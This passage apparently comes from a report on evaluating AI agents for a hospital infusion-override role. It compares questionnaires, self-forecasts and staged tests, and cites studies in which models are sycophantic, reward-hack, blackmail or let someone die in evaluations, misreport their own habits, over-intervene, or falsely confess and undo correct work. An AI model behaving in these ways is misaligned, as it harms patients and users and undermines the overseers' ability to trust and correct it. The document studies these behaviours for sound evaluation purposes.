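About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction Han and colleagues expected from research on people, compared with the 50% that guessing would get right.

The direction of the link between trait scores and behavior depended on which models were compared. Across all 12 models, higher conscientiousness went with more overconfidence, the reverse of the human pattern, but within the Qwen family it went with less. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the small models and more among the large ones. If the links were consistently in the wrong direction, the committee could read the scores backwards, but with these results it would not know which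 way to read a new model's scores.

The largest models did somewhat better. For Qwen3-235B, the links went in the same direction as in humans 82% of the time, which was reliably above chance. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 68% and 64%, but the uncertainty ranges for both included chance (50%).

Han and colleagues also tried to change the traits with a persona prompt, which tells a model what character to adopt. They measured how well each score distinguished runs with the persona from runs without it. For an agreeable persona, the coefficient was 3.95 for reported agreeableness but only 0.03 for sycophancy, which was not statistically significant. The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three versions of the prompt, so the persona may have had some effect on sycophancy, but a small one compared with its effect on the questionnaire scores.

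A persona with strong self-regulation raised the self-regulation score and raised the conscientiousness score even more, but it had no reliable effect on risk-taking. A vendor could presumably raise an infusion agent's conscientiousness score by adding a line about responsibility to its prompt, without changing which orders it blocks.

### Questions about a particular behaviour

The Big Five may be the wrong instrument for predicting specific behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. Traits summarise conduct across many situations, so they are weak predictors of conduct in any one situation.

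Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour. This theory predicts a specific act from a person's attitude towards it, the social pressure they feel, the control they think they have, and their intention. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. A Big Five item might read "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a planned-behaviour item is about whether the respondent intends to flip cards carefully in the card game.

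The study tested 11 models on versions of the same four tasks. For each task, the planned-behaviour questionnaire covered one of two policies, such as using independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. Each model supplied about 54 pairs of scores per task, from 27 combinations of settings for each of the two policies. The prompts did not tell the models to act in line with their questionnaire answers.

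When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between them averaged +0.40 across the three tasks in which behaviour is open to deliberate choice (risk, honesty and sycophancy). That is within the range for people. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were +0.06 to +0.07, which Kocielnik and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only three were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

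The models gave coherent descriptions of a personality, but these descriptions had little to do with how the models then behaved. Noisy answers do not explain the difference, because alpha, which measures how consistent the answers within a scale are, averaged between 0.79 and 0.86 for the Big Five scales when the models answered in the role of assigned characters. These values are close to those for people.

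The +0.40 correlation also needs some care because Kocielnik and colleagues deliberately gave the planned-behaviour questionnaire an advantage by letting it name the policy they used to score the behaviour. On the honesty and sycophancy tasks, the results formed two clusters, one for each policy, so most of the correlation came from the difference between policies. The card game was the only task where behaviour also rose gradually with the questionnaire score under a single policy.

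### Separate conversations

A language model generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, including its earlier answers. A questionnaire about independent judgement can therefore act as an instruction to be independent. To measure this effect, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings but put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

| Task and questionnaire scale | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour between the two set-ups |
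| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty, attitude | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy, intention | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk, intention | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

The link for sycophancy disappeared because the behaviour changed. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models switched to the other person's opinion 55% of the time. They switched 43% of the time after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and almost never after one about independent judgement. Someone who asked about independence and then ran the test in the same conversation would overestimate how often these models resist pressure without the questionnaire.

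Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions no task, reduced switching to 17%. In the card game, it raised the average number of cards from 8.9 to 13.2. The models' answers about their own sycophancy stayed fairly similar between conversations, with a correlation of +0.59, so repeating the questionnaire would have made the scores look dependable.

In use, the infusion agent will see an order, a chart and the hospital's dose limits, but normally not the answers it gave the committee months earlier. The relevant test therefore uses separate conversations. The hospital could keep the answers in the agent's prompt, but they would then be part of its instructions. The hospital would have to test whether they improve the agent's decisions about infusions, as with any other change to the prompt.

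Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour when the conversations were separate. Qwen3-235B, which had done best in the earlier study by Han and colleagues, fell from +0.72 to −0.14. The correlation that remained for honesty also came mainly from a few models, with three at 0.86 or more and seven at 0.15 or below. Assigning characters to the models made their questionnaire answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it.

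The negative correlation for implicit bias was almost unchanged after separation. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to make more stereotyped associations under the same settings. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training changed the models' explicit statements more than their associations.

### The comparison with hiring people

Employers have faced a similar choice between questionnaires and demonstrations of ability, and they have long records of how the people they hired performed. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated how well common hiring methods predict job performance. Employers can observe performance only among the people they hire, and earlier reviewers often overcorrected for this. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula for pairs to the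 revised correlations.

| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer of two performs better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness scale about conduct at work | 0.25 | 58% |
| General conscientiousness scale | 0.19 | 56% |

In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a test engine. An integrity test is a questionnaire on topics such as attitudes to theft and rule-breaking. Work samples predict job performance clearly better than a general conscientiousness scale, but only slightly better than integrity tests. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, predict it better than work samples.

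These figures suggest that a measure designed around the job usually predicts more than a broad description of character. They do not support a general rule that performance predicts better than traits. Just asking about conscientiousness at work, instead of in general, raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.25. Kocielnik and colleagues also found an advantage for specific questions, though in models most of that advantage depended on keeping the answers in the conversation.

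A test that works on people is not automatically valid for an AI model. The hiring figures come from employers who tested people and then rated their work, usually over months of ordinary conditions. Even for people, those ratings may be a poor guide to how someone acts in a rare emergency.

### The case for measuring model personality

Serapio-García and colleagues make the best-developed case for giving personality tests to models, published in peer-reviewed form in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models and found that the quality of the measurements depended heavily on the model. The base version of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM gave unreliable answers, with alphas (a measure of internal consistency) from −0.55 to 0.67. Its instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the strongest models, including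 GPT-4o, scores on two different Big Five tests correlated at about 0.90. A failed test on a small or untuned model is therefore weak evidence against testing the large ones that a hospital would buy.

They also showed that prompts could set a trait at any of nine levels, and that the measured scores followed the intended order closely in 11 of 12 models. The assigned traits affected the social media posts the models wrote. If an agent's job is to talk to patients, its manner is part of its behaviour, and a personality score might predict it well.

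Serapio-García and colleagues tested validity by comparing the Big Five scores with 11 other questionnaires. For example, they compared reported agreeableness with reported aggression, and reported conscientiousness with the value placed on achievement. High correlations show that a model answers related questions consistently. The researchers suggest that the mechanisms that help models follow instructions and understand language also help them emulate personality in related content. A model could therefore pass such a test by using its knowledge of how agreeable people describe themselves, regardless of how it would act on a disputed drug order.

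Serapio-García says in St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that the method can test how well an AI evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world, and that rules are pointless if nobody knows what they measure. On that view, the method should produce results like those of Han and colleagues and Kocielnik and colleagues when an evaluation falls short, and the remedy is a better questionnaire.

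Some evidence suggests that changing a model's assigned personality can affect more than its style. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) report that it alters results on tests of capability and safety. This would qualify the finding that personas have weak effects on sycophancy and risk-taking. But the result comes from changing the prompt, which can affect behaviour even if questionnaire scores are a poor guide to how.

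Defenders can also point to differences between models, which are closer to the committee's problem. Kocielnik and colleagues consider questionnaires useful for choosing between models. In the card game, they found that models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected from people. However, models with higher average openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

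Eleven models are too few to settle whether broad traits are linked to behaviour. In a sample that small, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Researchers would need nearly 200 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, which is typical for human traits. Many available models are not independent, because they share a developer or much of their training. A weak link could therefore exist without anyone having shown it, but it would be of little practical use to a committee choosing among five or six products.

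### How far the tasks are from an emergency override

The models turned over imaginary cards, sorted words, rated their confidence and answered dilemmas. None of these tasks was an emergency override, since the models had no patient, no deadline and no power to stop a person from acting. Kocielnik and colleagues used short, single-turn prompts and caution that extended work with tools may show different patterns. Both sets of models also predate the strongest current ones, so the particular correlations may not hold for those.

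Sycophancy is closest to the committee's concern, because an agent that yields too readily will let the tenfold heparin error through when a confident doctor insists on it. But the moral dilemmas had no objectively correct answer, so a model that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong. On the ward there is a correct answer in both cases, and the agent should give way to the doctor on the noradrenaline but not on the heparin.

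Even a perfect measure of agreeableness would not separate those cases, because getting both orders right depends on clinical competence. A more deferential agent would probably make fewer false overrides but more missed ones. Conscientiousness is no clearer a guide, since a conscientious agent might enforce the hospital's limit on the noradrenaline.

A planned-behaviour questionnaire could ask about exactly this situation, which would be close to asking the agent to predict its own conduct. To validate the questionnaire, researchers would have to give it to many agents and record, in separate conversations, which orders each one blocked in simulated emergencies. The committee could then use the recorded decisions directly for those agents. The questionnaire would save work only on later agents, and only if their answers still predicted which orders they would block.

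## Asking a model how it would behave

The committee could skip trait questionnaires and ask the infusion agent directly about the noradrenaline order. It could ask "Would you override this doctor?" to get a forecast of the agent's own conduct, or "How sure are you that this order is dangerous?" to get its confidence in one decision. An agent could do well on one question and badly on the other, because a good forecast requires knowledge of the agent, while a good confidence figure mainly requires knowledge of noradrenaline and shock. The committee would want the forecast before granting any authority, and the confidence figure each time an order comes through.

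### Forecasts of the agent's own conduct

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such forecasts on nine public evaluations. Five cover demographic bias, sycophancy, exam knowledge, lying under pressure, and reward hacking, in which a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. The other four involve agents. One puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool, two record how an airline-booking agent handles requests that break its policy, and one gives an agent whose goals are threatened the chance to blackmail, leak documents or let someone die. The study had twelve model entries. Six were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with its reasoning mode on and off.

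In each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model misbehaved in a range of situations, asked the model to predict the rate for each situation, and correlated the predictions with the measurements. For sycophancy, each situation is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on another. A high correlation means that the model can tell in which situations it is more likely to misbehave, but its predicted rates may still be too high or too low, and a model with a higher correlation is not necessarily safer.

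They then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has some self-knowledge, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general.

| What the predictor had to go on | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when the question was about AI agents in general |
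| The model's measured rates in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 read the same record |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 when the question was about AI agents in general |
| Other models' measured rates, with no question asked | none | +0.53 |

The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the generic question may be no better, but asking the model about itself had no detectable advantage. Other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than its own forecasts did.

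Models forecast their own behavior poorly even where they behave very differently from one another. They differ little in exam knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. For the airline agent's policy violations, the share was about 97%, and the models' forecasts were among the worst. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that training does not reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. If so, the infusion agent and its competitors would give the committee much the same answer, which would not help it choose between them.

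The forecasts were also too favourable. Predictions made from a description alone averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below in the evaluation with the forbidden tool. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general lowered the predictions by 15 points on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful.

Spelling out the behaviour often made this worse. One Gemini model's average forecast for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% when the question described it as picking the wrong answer for points. A committee that asks an agent "Would you ever withhold a drug from a dying patient?" should expect it to answer "no" even if it would block the noradrenaline.

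Larger models' forecasts were not clearly better than small models'. The difference was 0.02 in the larger models' favour, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest advantage is possible. Blandfort and Pawar also trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. This improved some predictions about the behaviour in the records, but it also changed how the models behaved, so a trained model's predictions partly described its behaviour before training.

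### Habits that models report and habits they show

Models also misreport their ordinary working habits. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, with a simulated user who answered questions and gave feedback. Another model labelled every run for 23 habits, such as whether the agent asked for missing information. Fourteen of the 18 models then answered multiple-choice questions about the same habits ten times each, with instructions to report what they usually do rather than what an ideal assistant should do.

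| Habit | Share of answers choosing it | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admits its mistake explicitly when a user finds a problem | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Qualifies a conclusion with its uncertainty or limits | 100% | 31.3% |
| Explains a conflict between requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| States its assumptions when information is missing | 62.1% | 35.5% |
| Shows no check of its first result | 75.7% | 59.6% |

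The two columns measure slightly different things. A model that does something in 40% of tasks, more often than any alternative, could truthfully choose it every time as its typical behaviour. This difference does not explain the mismatch in the first row, because explicit admission was the most frequent answer for all 14 models (tied in one case) but the most common observed behaviour for only one. The last row shows that not all the errors make the model look better.

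On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random answers. The same answers matched other models' behaviour 48.7% of the time. The models had stable habits. A profile built from a tenth of the tasks was closest to the same model's profile on the remaining tasks about 80% of the time.

A few models' answers may match their own behaviour slightly better than they match other models' behaviour. Claude Opus 5's answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the habits and other models' on 31.8%, but with only 23 habits, the difference is about six questions.

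If the infusion agent holds up a correct order and the nurse objects, it needs to admit its mistake so that she can trust the next reading on the screen. The agent's assurance that it would admit the mistake is poor evidence. The committee could instead count how often it admits such mistakes in recorded runs.

### From a described case to an agent with tools

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives a reason to expect such gaps even when a model answers sincerely. The question goes to a language model, but the hospital would install an agent, which is that model inside a scaffold, the software that gathers information for the model, turns its output into actions, and stores information for later use. Anyone who treats the model's answer as a forecast assumes that adding the scaffold won't change its behaviour. The paper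 lists four differences that could make this assumption false.

A written scenario tells the model that the patient is in shock and that the dose is deliberate, whereas an agent on the ward has to recognise shock from a mix of monitor readings, laboratory results, old notes and unrelated messages. A questionnaire also usually offers a few ready-made options, while an agent builds its response out of small steps that can each look harmless on their own, such as looking up a limit, paging a pharmacist and pausing the pump.

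An agent also acts over many rounds. The doctor may repeat the order, the pump may report a fault, and an early mistake can affect later steps. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model works through the problem by adding stored memory and prompting it to plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's best evidence comes from comparing the same model in conversation and as an agent. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents, even without tricks to get around their training. In another experiment they cite, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence is less relevant. One scaffold raised a model's success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that scaffolds affect ability but is little evidence of whether an agent will give way to a doctor. They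 call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

Blandfort and Pawar's results support part of the argument. When models saw the exact test items, their forecasts correlated with behaviour at about +0.31 on average across the five evaluations without agents, and at about +0.14 across the four with them. Some of that difference may arise because any long interaction is hard to forecast from its opening, which is all the models saw of each agentic run. But when models had only a bare description, their forecasts also failed for single chat answers, with an average correlation of about +0.02, so tools and scaffolds are not the only obstacle.

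Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would accept a questionnaire for agents if someone showed that it works. They suggest testing it on models that developers trained to have a known fault. The vendor could train one version of the infusion agent to block every dose above the hospital's limit and then ask it about the noradrenaline. If that version also answered that it would defer to the doctor, the committee could discard the question.

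### Stated preferences that did predict behaviour

Some studies have found that a model's stated preferences do predict its behavior. The clearest is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every pair from a set of 72, and ranked the entities from the answers. In separate queries, the models advised a user on which entity to donate to. Keeping the queries separate avoids the problem that Kocielnik and colleagues found when the questionnaire and task share a conversation.

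| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
| --- | --- |
| Advice on which of two entities should get a donation | Rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83, with more refusals for less-preferred entities |
| Accuracy on reading questions that would earn an entity a donation | Higher for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no significant relation in two |
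| Performance on agentic tasks | No evidence of an effect |

The correlations for advice are far higher than any in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the decision was subjective, which they note may have implicitly permitted the models to use their own preferences. The correlation weakened as the task became less like giving an opinion, and it disappeared when the models worked with tools. The infusion agent's job is much more like the tasks at the bottom of the table than those at the top.

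*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) ranked 3,302 values for each model using graded answers to chat questions, rather than models' descriptions of themselves. Each of the 43,960 questions set two values against each other. On questions not used to fit the rankings, they predicted which value would win between 62% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. For four models whose rankings had done well on those questions, the predictions were also right more often than chance in longer conversations on 20 pairs of values. But rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values mostly failed to reduce its refusals. The successful predictions are evidence that observing a model's behaviour can help predict what it will do, at least when the new setting resembles the old one.

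Slama and colleagues describe two earlier studies that are often cited on the same side. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that models' preferences are coherent enough to treat as a utility function, a single scale of how much the model values each outcome, and that larger models are more coherent. But preferences can be coherent without influencing behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), such scales predicted an average of 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices, but those choices were also between described outcomes.

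Chiu and colleagues, also in 2025, inferred models' priorities from their choices in dilemmas and found that, across models, these priorities correlated with risky behaviour on a separate benchmark. But the priorities were broad values such as truthfulness and care, and they again came from choices, not from the models' descriptions of themselves.

Stated preferences can also make a model look better than it behaves when its own payoff is at stake. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their choices did in three games that set private gain against the common good. Choices in one game helped predict choices in another.

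### Watching instead of asking

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that developers have to test agents in realistic scenarios. But observation can also fail, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they tried a low-effort form of it. They had GPT-5.5 write new proxy scenarios from a description of a behaviour. They then ran each model through these scenarios and used how often it showed the behaviour to predict its rate in the original evaluation.

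Proxy scenarios were the most expensive method tested, but their correlation with behaviour was only +0.14 on average. It was −0.15 for reward hacking and +0.29 for sycophancy. The exception was the evaluation with blackmail, leaks and deaths, where the correlation was +0.56, higher than for any other method.

Giving GPT-5.5 the original test material did not help, and in the blackmail evaluation it lowered the correlation to +0.27. The new scenarios copied surface details, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely the conflict that had led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly all the copies of the scenario in which an agent could let someone die, even though they had misbehaved at rates of up to 85% in the original. When GPT-5.5 had only a short description to work from, it had focused on the decision itself.

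Asking reached +0.24 only with models that had seen the exact test items. With only a description to start from, asking scored +0.04 and watching scored +0.14, so these results do not show that asking is better than watching. They also do not measure how well simulation predicts real use, because the behaviour being predicted also came from staged tests. They show that one staged test can be a poor substitute for another meant to measure the same thing.

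A mock-up for the infusion agent could have an accurate pump screen, realistic charts and a convincing nurse, but no justified order above the limit. The committee would then learn almost nothing from it about false vetoes when patients are in shock. It could learn more from a simpler test built around such an order.

### Confidence in a single decision

An agent's confidence is calibrated if events it gives a certain probability happen at that rate. The figures below are invented and describe the ward discussed earlier, where 100 of the 100,000 orders are dangerous.

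| Agent's stated probability of danger | Orders | Dangerous orders | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 50% | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 10% | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 24 | 1.6% |
| 0% | 98,000 | 6 | 0.006% |

This agent is badly overconfident when the rates it states are highest. That would do harm if it moved an order across a threshold, but it moves none under the costs used earlier, which put the threshold at about 2% for a hold and 17% for a veto. Whether the hospital used the stated or the observed rates, the orders in the first two rows would justify a veto, those in the third would justify a hold, and the rest would justify neither.

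Graded confidence can also justify authority that a simple alarm cannot. The earlier detector raised too many false alarms for a veto to be worthwhile. A veto limited to the 100 orders in the first two rows would prevent a net 38 × 50 − 62 × 10 = 1,280 units of harm. Holding the same orders for review would prevent 1,838 if reviewers recognised every dangerous one, so the veto is better only if they would catch fewer than about 71% of the dangerous orders.

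A single calibration score could mislead the committee. One common score averages the gap between stated and observed rates over all orders, and for this agent it is about 0.05 percentage points. That looks excellent only because 98% of the orders are safe and the agent correctly rates them as safe. An agent that gave every order a 0.1% chance of being dangerous would get a perfect score of zero and never stop anything. The committee needs the whole table and a separate one for emergencies. Suppose 15 of the 40 orders that the agent gave a 90% chance of being dangerous were for patients in shock, and only one of those 15 was dangerous. The observed rate would be about 7% for those orders and 76% for the other 25.

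In 2026 research on agents, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their accuracy in each exam subject. The forecasts correlated with the results at +0.06 when the models were given a description and +0.43 when they saw the questions. A generic version that didn't ask about the model itself did about as well, at +0.40, so the models were probably judging how hard the questions were. The hospital wants that kind of judgement about an infusion order. But the models predicted higher accuracy when asked about themselves, which is a reason to ask "how likely is this order to be dangerous?" rather than "how likely are you to be right?"

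Song and colleagues found that models qualified their conclusions in only 31.3% of cases, which suggests that an agent's tone is a poor guide to its certainty. A message without caveats may just be how that model writes. The hospital should have the agent record its certainty as a number for every order, including those it lets through.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its probabilities and its choice, then infer what relative weighting of errors best explains its decisions. If the infusion agent vetoed every order that it rated above 5%, it would be acting as though a missed overdose were 19 times as bad as a needless veto. By the hospital's own figures, it is five times as bad. An agent can therefore have perfectly calibrated confidence and still override too often. The remedy is to have the agent supply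 only the probability and to apply the hospital's threshold to it.

None of these three studies tests whether events an agent calls 90% likely happen nine times in ten when it has the power to block a person. The hospital would have to test this on its own agent. During a trial in which the agent can't block orders, it could record a probability before anyone reviews the order, and pharmacists could judge the flagged orders and a sample of the others. The trial would have to use the same prompt and tools the hospital intends to use later, and a new version of the model would need a new table.

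Holds are the best place to start using these figures, because a needless hold does little harm. With 32 dangerous orders out of 400, the true rate in the 10% row is probably between 5.5% and 11%, which is above the threshold for a hold and below the one for a veto. The true rate in the 1% row could be above or below the 2% threshold for a hold, but a wrong decision about an order so close to the threshold does little harm. For patients in shock, one order out of 15 was dangerous, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. Until the hospital has many more such cases, the agent's confidence should trigger at most a warning for these patients, not a hold.

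## Testing agents in simulated emergencies

One ward sees too few patients in shock to test the infusion agent, so the committee can simulate cases. It connects the agent to a test pump and an invented patient's chart, gives it the authority it would have on the ward, and records what it does. Because the committee writes the charts, it can run a hundred cases of shock in an afternoon and know the right answer to each beforehand.

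### Matched pairs of cases

Each case in which the agent should override people needs a matching case in which it should not, because an agent that blocked every order would pass a test made up only of emergencies. The two cases should look as similar as possible apart from the facts that determine whether overriding is right.

A test might pair two simulated cases with the same very high noradrenaline order, from the same doctor at the same time of night. In the first, the patient's blood pressure is normal and the doctor's note gives a dose a tenth as large, so the order is a slip and the agent should stop it. In the second, the patient's blood pressure has collapsed and smaller doses have failed, so the agent should let the order go ahead. An agent that only compares doses with the hospital's limit will treat both cases alike and get one wrong.

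Stopping a bad decision does not always improve the outcome, so deciding which answer is right in a test takes some care. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied oversight systems that interrupt AI agents when the agents seem likely to fail. Interrupting can help in one situation but not in another with the same risk of failure. To measure this, the researchers replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point and tried each option from there. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, they trained one supervisor to predict failure and another to predict the benefit of intervening. The one trained to predict benefit lost far less by its choices (0.09 against 0.51 on their scale), though the gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

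The committee could likewise run each case twice in a patient simulator, once with the override and once without. If the simulated patient does no better with the override, the case belongs with those that call for restraint.

Interruptions can also cause harm. In an experiment from *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a supervising model interrupted an agent that was answering questions, and the agent's success rate fell from 57.0% to 54.0% even at the supervisor's best setting. A simple rule that interrupted equally often did about as much damage, so the harm seemed to come mostly from the interruptions themselves rather than their timing. A staged test on the ward should therefore include the nurse's work after a hold, in case she loses her place and makes a new mistake.

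The restraint cases matter even more because language models often seem too ready to act. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) tested GPT-4o as an adviser on which university students needed help. At one point in the term, the reference policy called for no action for 70.1% of students, but the model recommended action for 73.5% of all students. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models that watched students work on brain teasers stepped in 94% of the time, compared with 74% for people. Neither task was an emergency, but a test made up only of emergencies would reward this readiness to act.

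Intervening more often can make an agent's choices better or worse. *HALO* (2026) compared pairs of models at the same moments in the same tasks and had people judge whether each choice to act or hold back was acceptable. At 201 of these moments, a larger Qwen model intervened 27 percentage points more often than a smaller one, and its share of acceptable choices was 14 points higher. At 623 other moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its share of acceptable choices was 15 points lower. It gained 6 points from good interventions and lost 21 from intervening when it should have held back.

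Holding back can also take an agent as much work as intervening. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands before an acceptable decision to hold back and 14.7 before an acceptable intervention. The committee should record what the infusion agent looked up in each case, so that it can distinguish an agent that checked the blood pressure and let the order stand from one that never opened the chart.

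### What to score

The staged cases can supply five scores. The first two come directly from the matched pairs, and the other three need extra events in the script.

| Score | What the test records | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed overrides | How often the agent lets a harmful order through | The tenfold heparin dose reaches the patient |
| False overrides | How often it blocks an order that should stand | The patient in shock waits for noradrenaline |
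| Timing | When it acts, compared with when it had enough evidence and when harm began | It stops the heparin after ten minutes of infusion |
| Obedience to a countermand | Whether it gives way to people who may overrule it, and only to them | The pharmacist lifts a veto and the pump stays locked |
| Return of control | When it stops acting, and how it leaves the equipment | It keeps adjusting the dose after the nurse has taken over |

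An override can come too early or too late. If the laboratory result that proves an order dangerous arrives at 02:10, an agent that blocks the order at 02:05 is guessing, even if it turns out to be right. For each case, the committee should set a window that runs from when the chart contains enough evidence to when stopping the drug no longer prevents the harm, and should count any later override as missed.

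When an agent intervenes also depends on its instructions. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, the models typically stepped in about a quarter of the way through a student's work, while people waited until about three-quarters. Under a second set of monitoring conditions, the models stepped in much later and 23 percentage points less often, but people's behavior changed little. The hospital therefore needs to test timing, as well as confidence, with its own prompt.

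Obedience is harder to score because the agent has to obey some people even when they are wrong. If the pharmacist lifts a block, the agent should release the pump even if it disagrees, though it can record its objection. If the nurse insists that the agent is faulty, the agent should keep the block and call someone who can lift it. The script therefore needs both correct and mistaken orders to reverse the agent's decisions, from people with authority and from people without it.

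Agents that give way too easily can do damage beyond the order in question. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that users falsely accused of mistakes. Some confessed to errors they had not made and undid correct work. Requiring checkable evidence before any such reversal reduced the severity of the false confessions by about 57%. Suppose the nurse wrongly tells the infusion agent that it has misread the patient's weight. A compliant agent might replace the correct weight in the chart with a wrong one, which every later dose check would then use. The committee could pair this case with one in which the nurse is right.

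To test how the agent returns control, the committee can end the emergency partway through the exercise by having the patient's blood pressure recover, or by having the nurse come back to the bedside and take over the pump. The recording shows how long the agent goes on acting, what rate it leaves the pump at, whether it tells the nurse what it changed, and whether it seizes control again a minute later.

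### Two agents compared

Suppose the committee tests two competing agents on 100 matched pairs of scenarios. Each pair has one true emergency, in which the agent should override people, and one false emergency.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides in 100 true emergencies | 95 | 80 |
| Overrides in 100 matched false ones | 20 | 2 |
| Pairs with both answers right | 75 to 80 | 78 to 80 |
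| Share of overrides that are right, if 1 case in 1,000 is a true emergency | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Agent A looks clearly better than B when they are tested only on true emergencies. The two agents get both answers right on nearly the same number of pairs, but A's mistakes are mostly false overrides and B's are mostly missed ones. This difference matters when true emergencies are rare. Among 100,000 orders with 100 true emergencies, A would make 95 right overrides and 19,980 false ones, while B would make 80 and 1,998. About 0.5% of A's overrides would be right, compared with about 4% of B's. With the costs used earlier, a hold requires about 2% and a veto 17%, so B's overrides are right often enough for a hold, but neither agent's are right often enough for a veto.

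This calculation assumes that every ordinary order is as confusing as the false emergencies in the test, which the committee designed to be confusing. Most orders on a ward look nothing like an emergency. Suppose instead that only 1 in 100 ordinary orders looks like one, and that neither agent ever blocks the rest.

| Per 100,000 orders | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right overrides | 95 | 80 |
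| False overrides | 200 | 20 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 32% | 80% |
| Net harm averted by holds | 4,550 | 3,980 |
| Net harm averted by vetoes | 2,750 | 3,800 |

Now both agents would justify either kind of authority, but agent A is better for holds and agent B for vetoes. A catches 15 more of every 100 true emergencies than B does, but it also blocks 18 more of every 100 lookalikes. With the harms assumed here, A is the better agent for holds if there are fewer than about 42 lookalikes per true emergency, but for vetoes only if there are fewer than about 4. The hospital would have to estimate that ratio from past orders, because no staged test can measure it.

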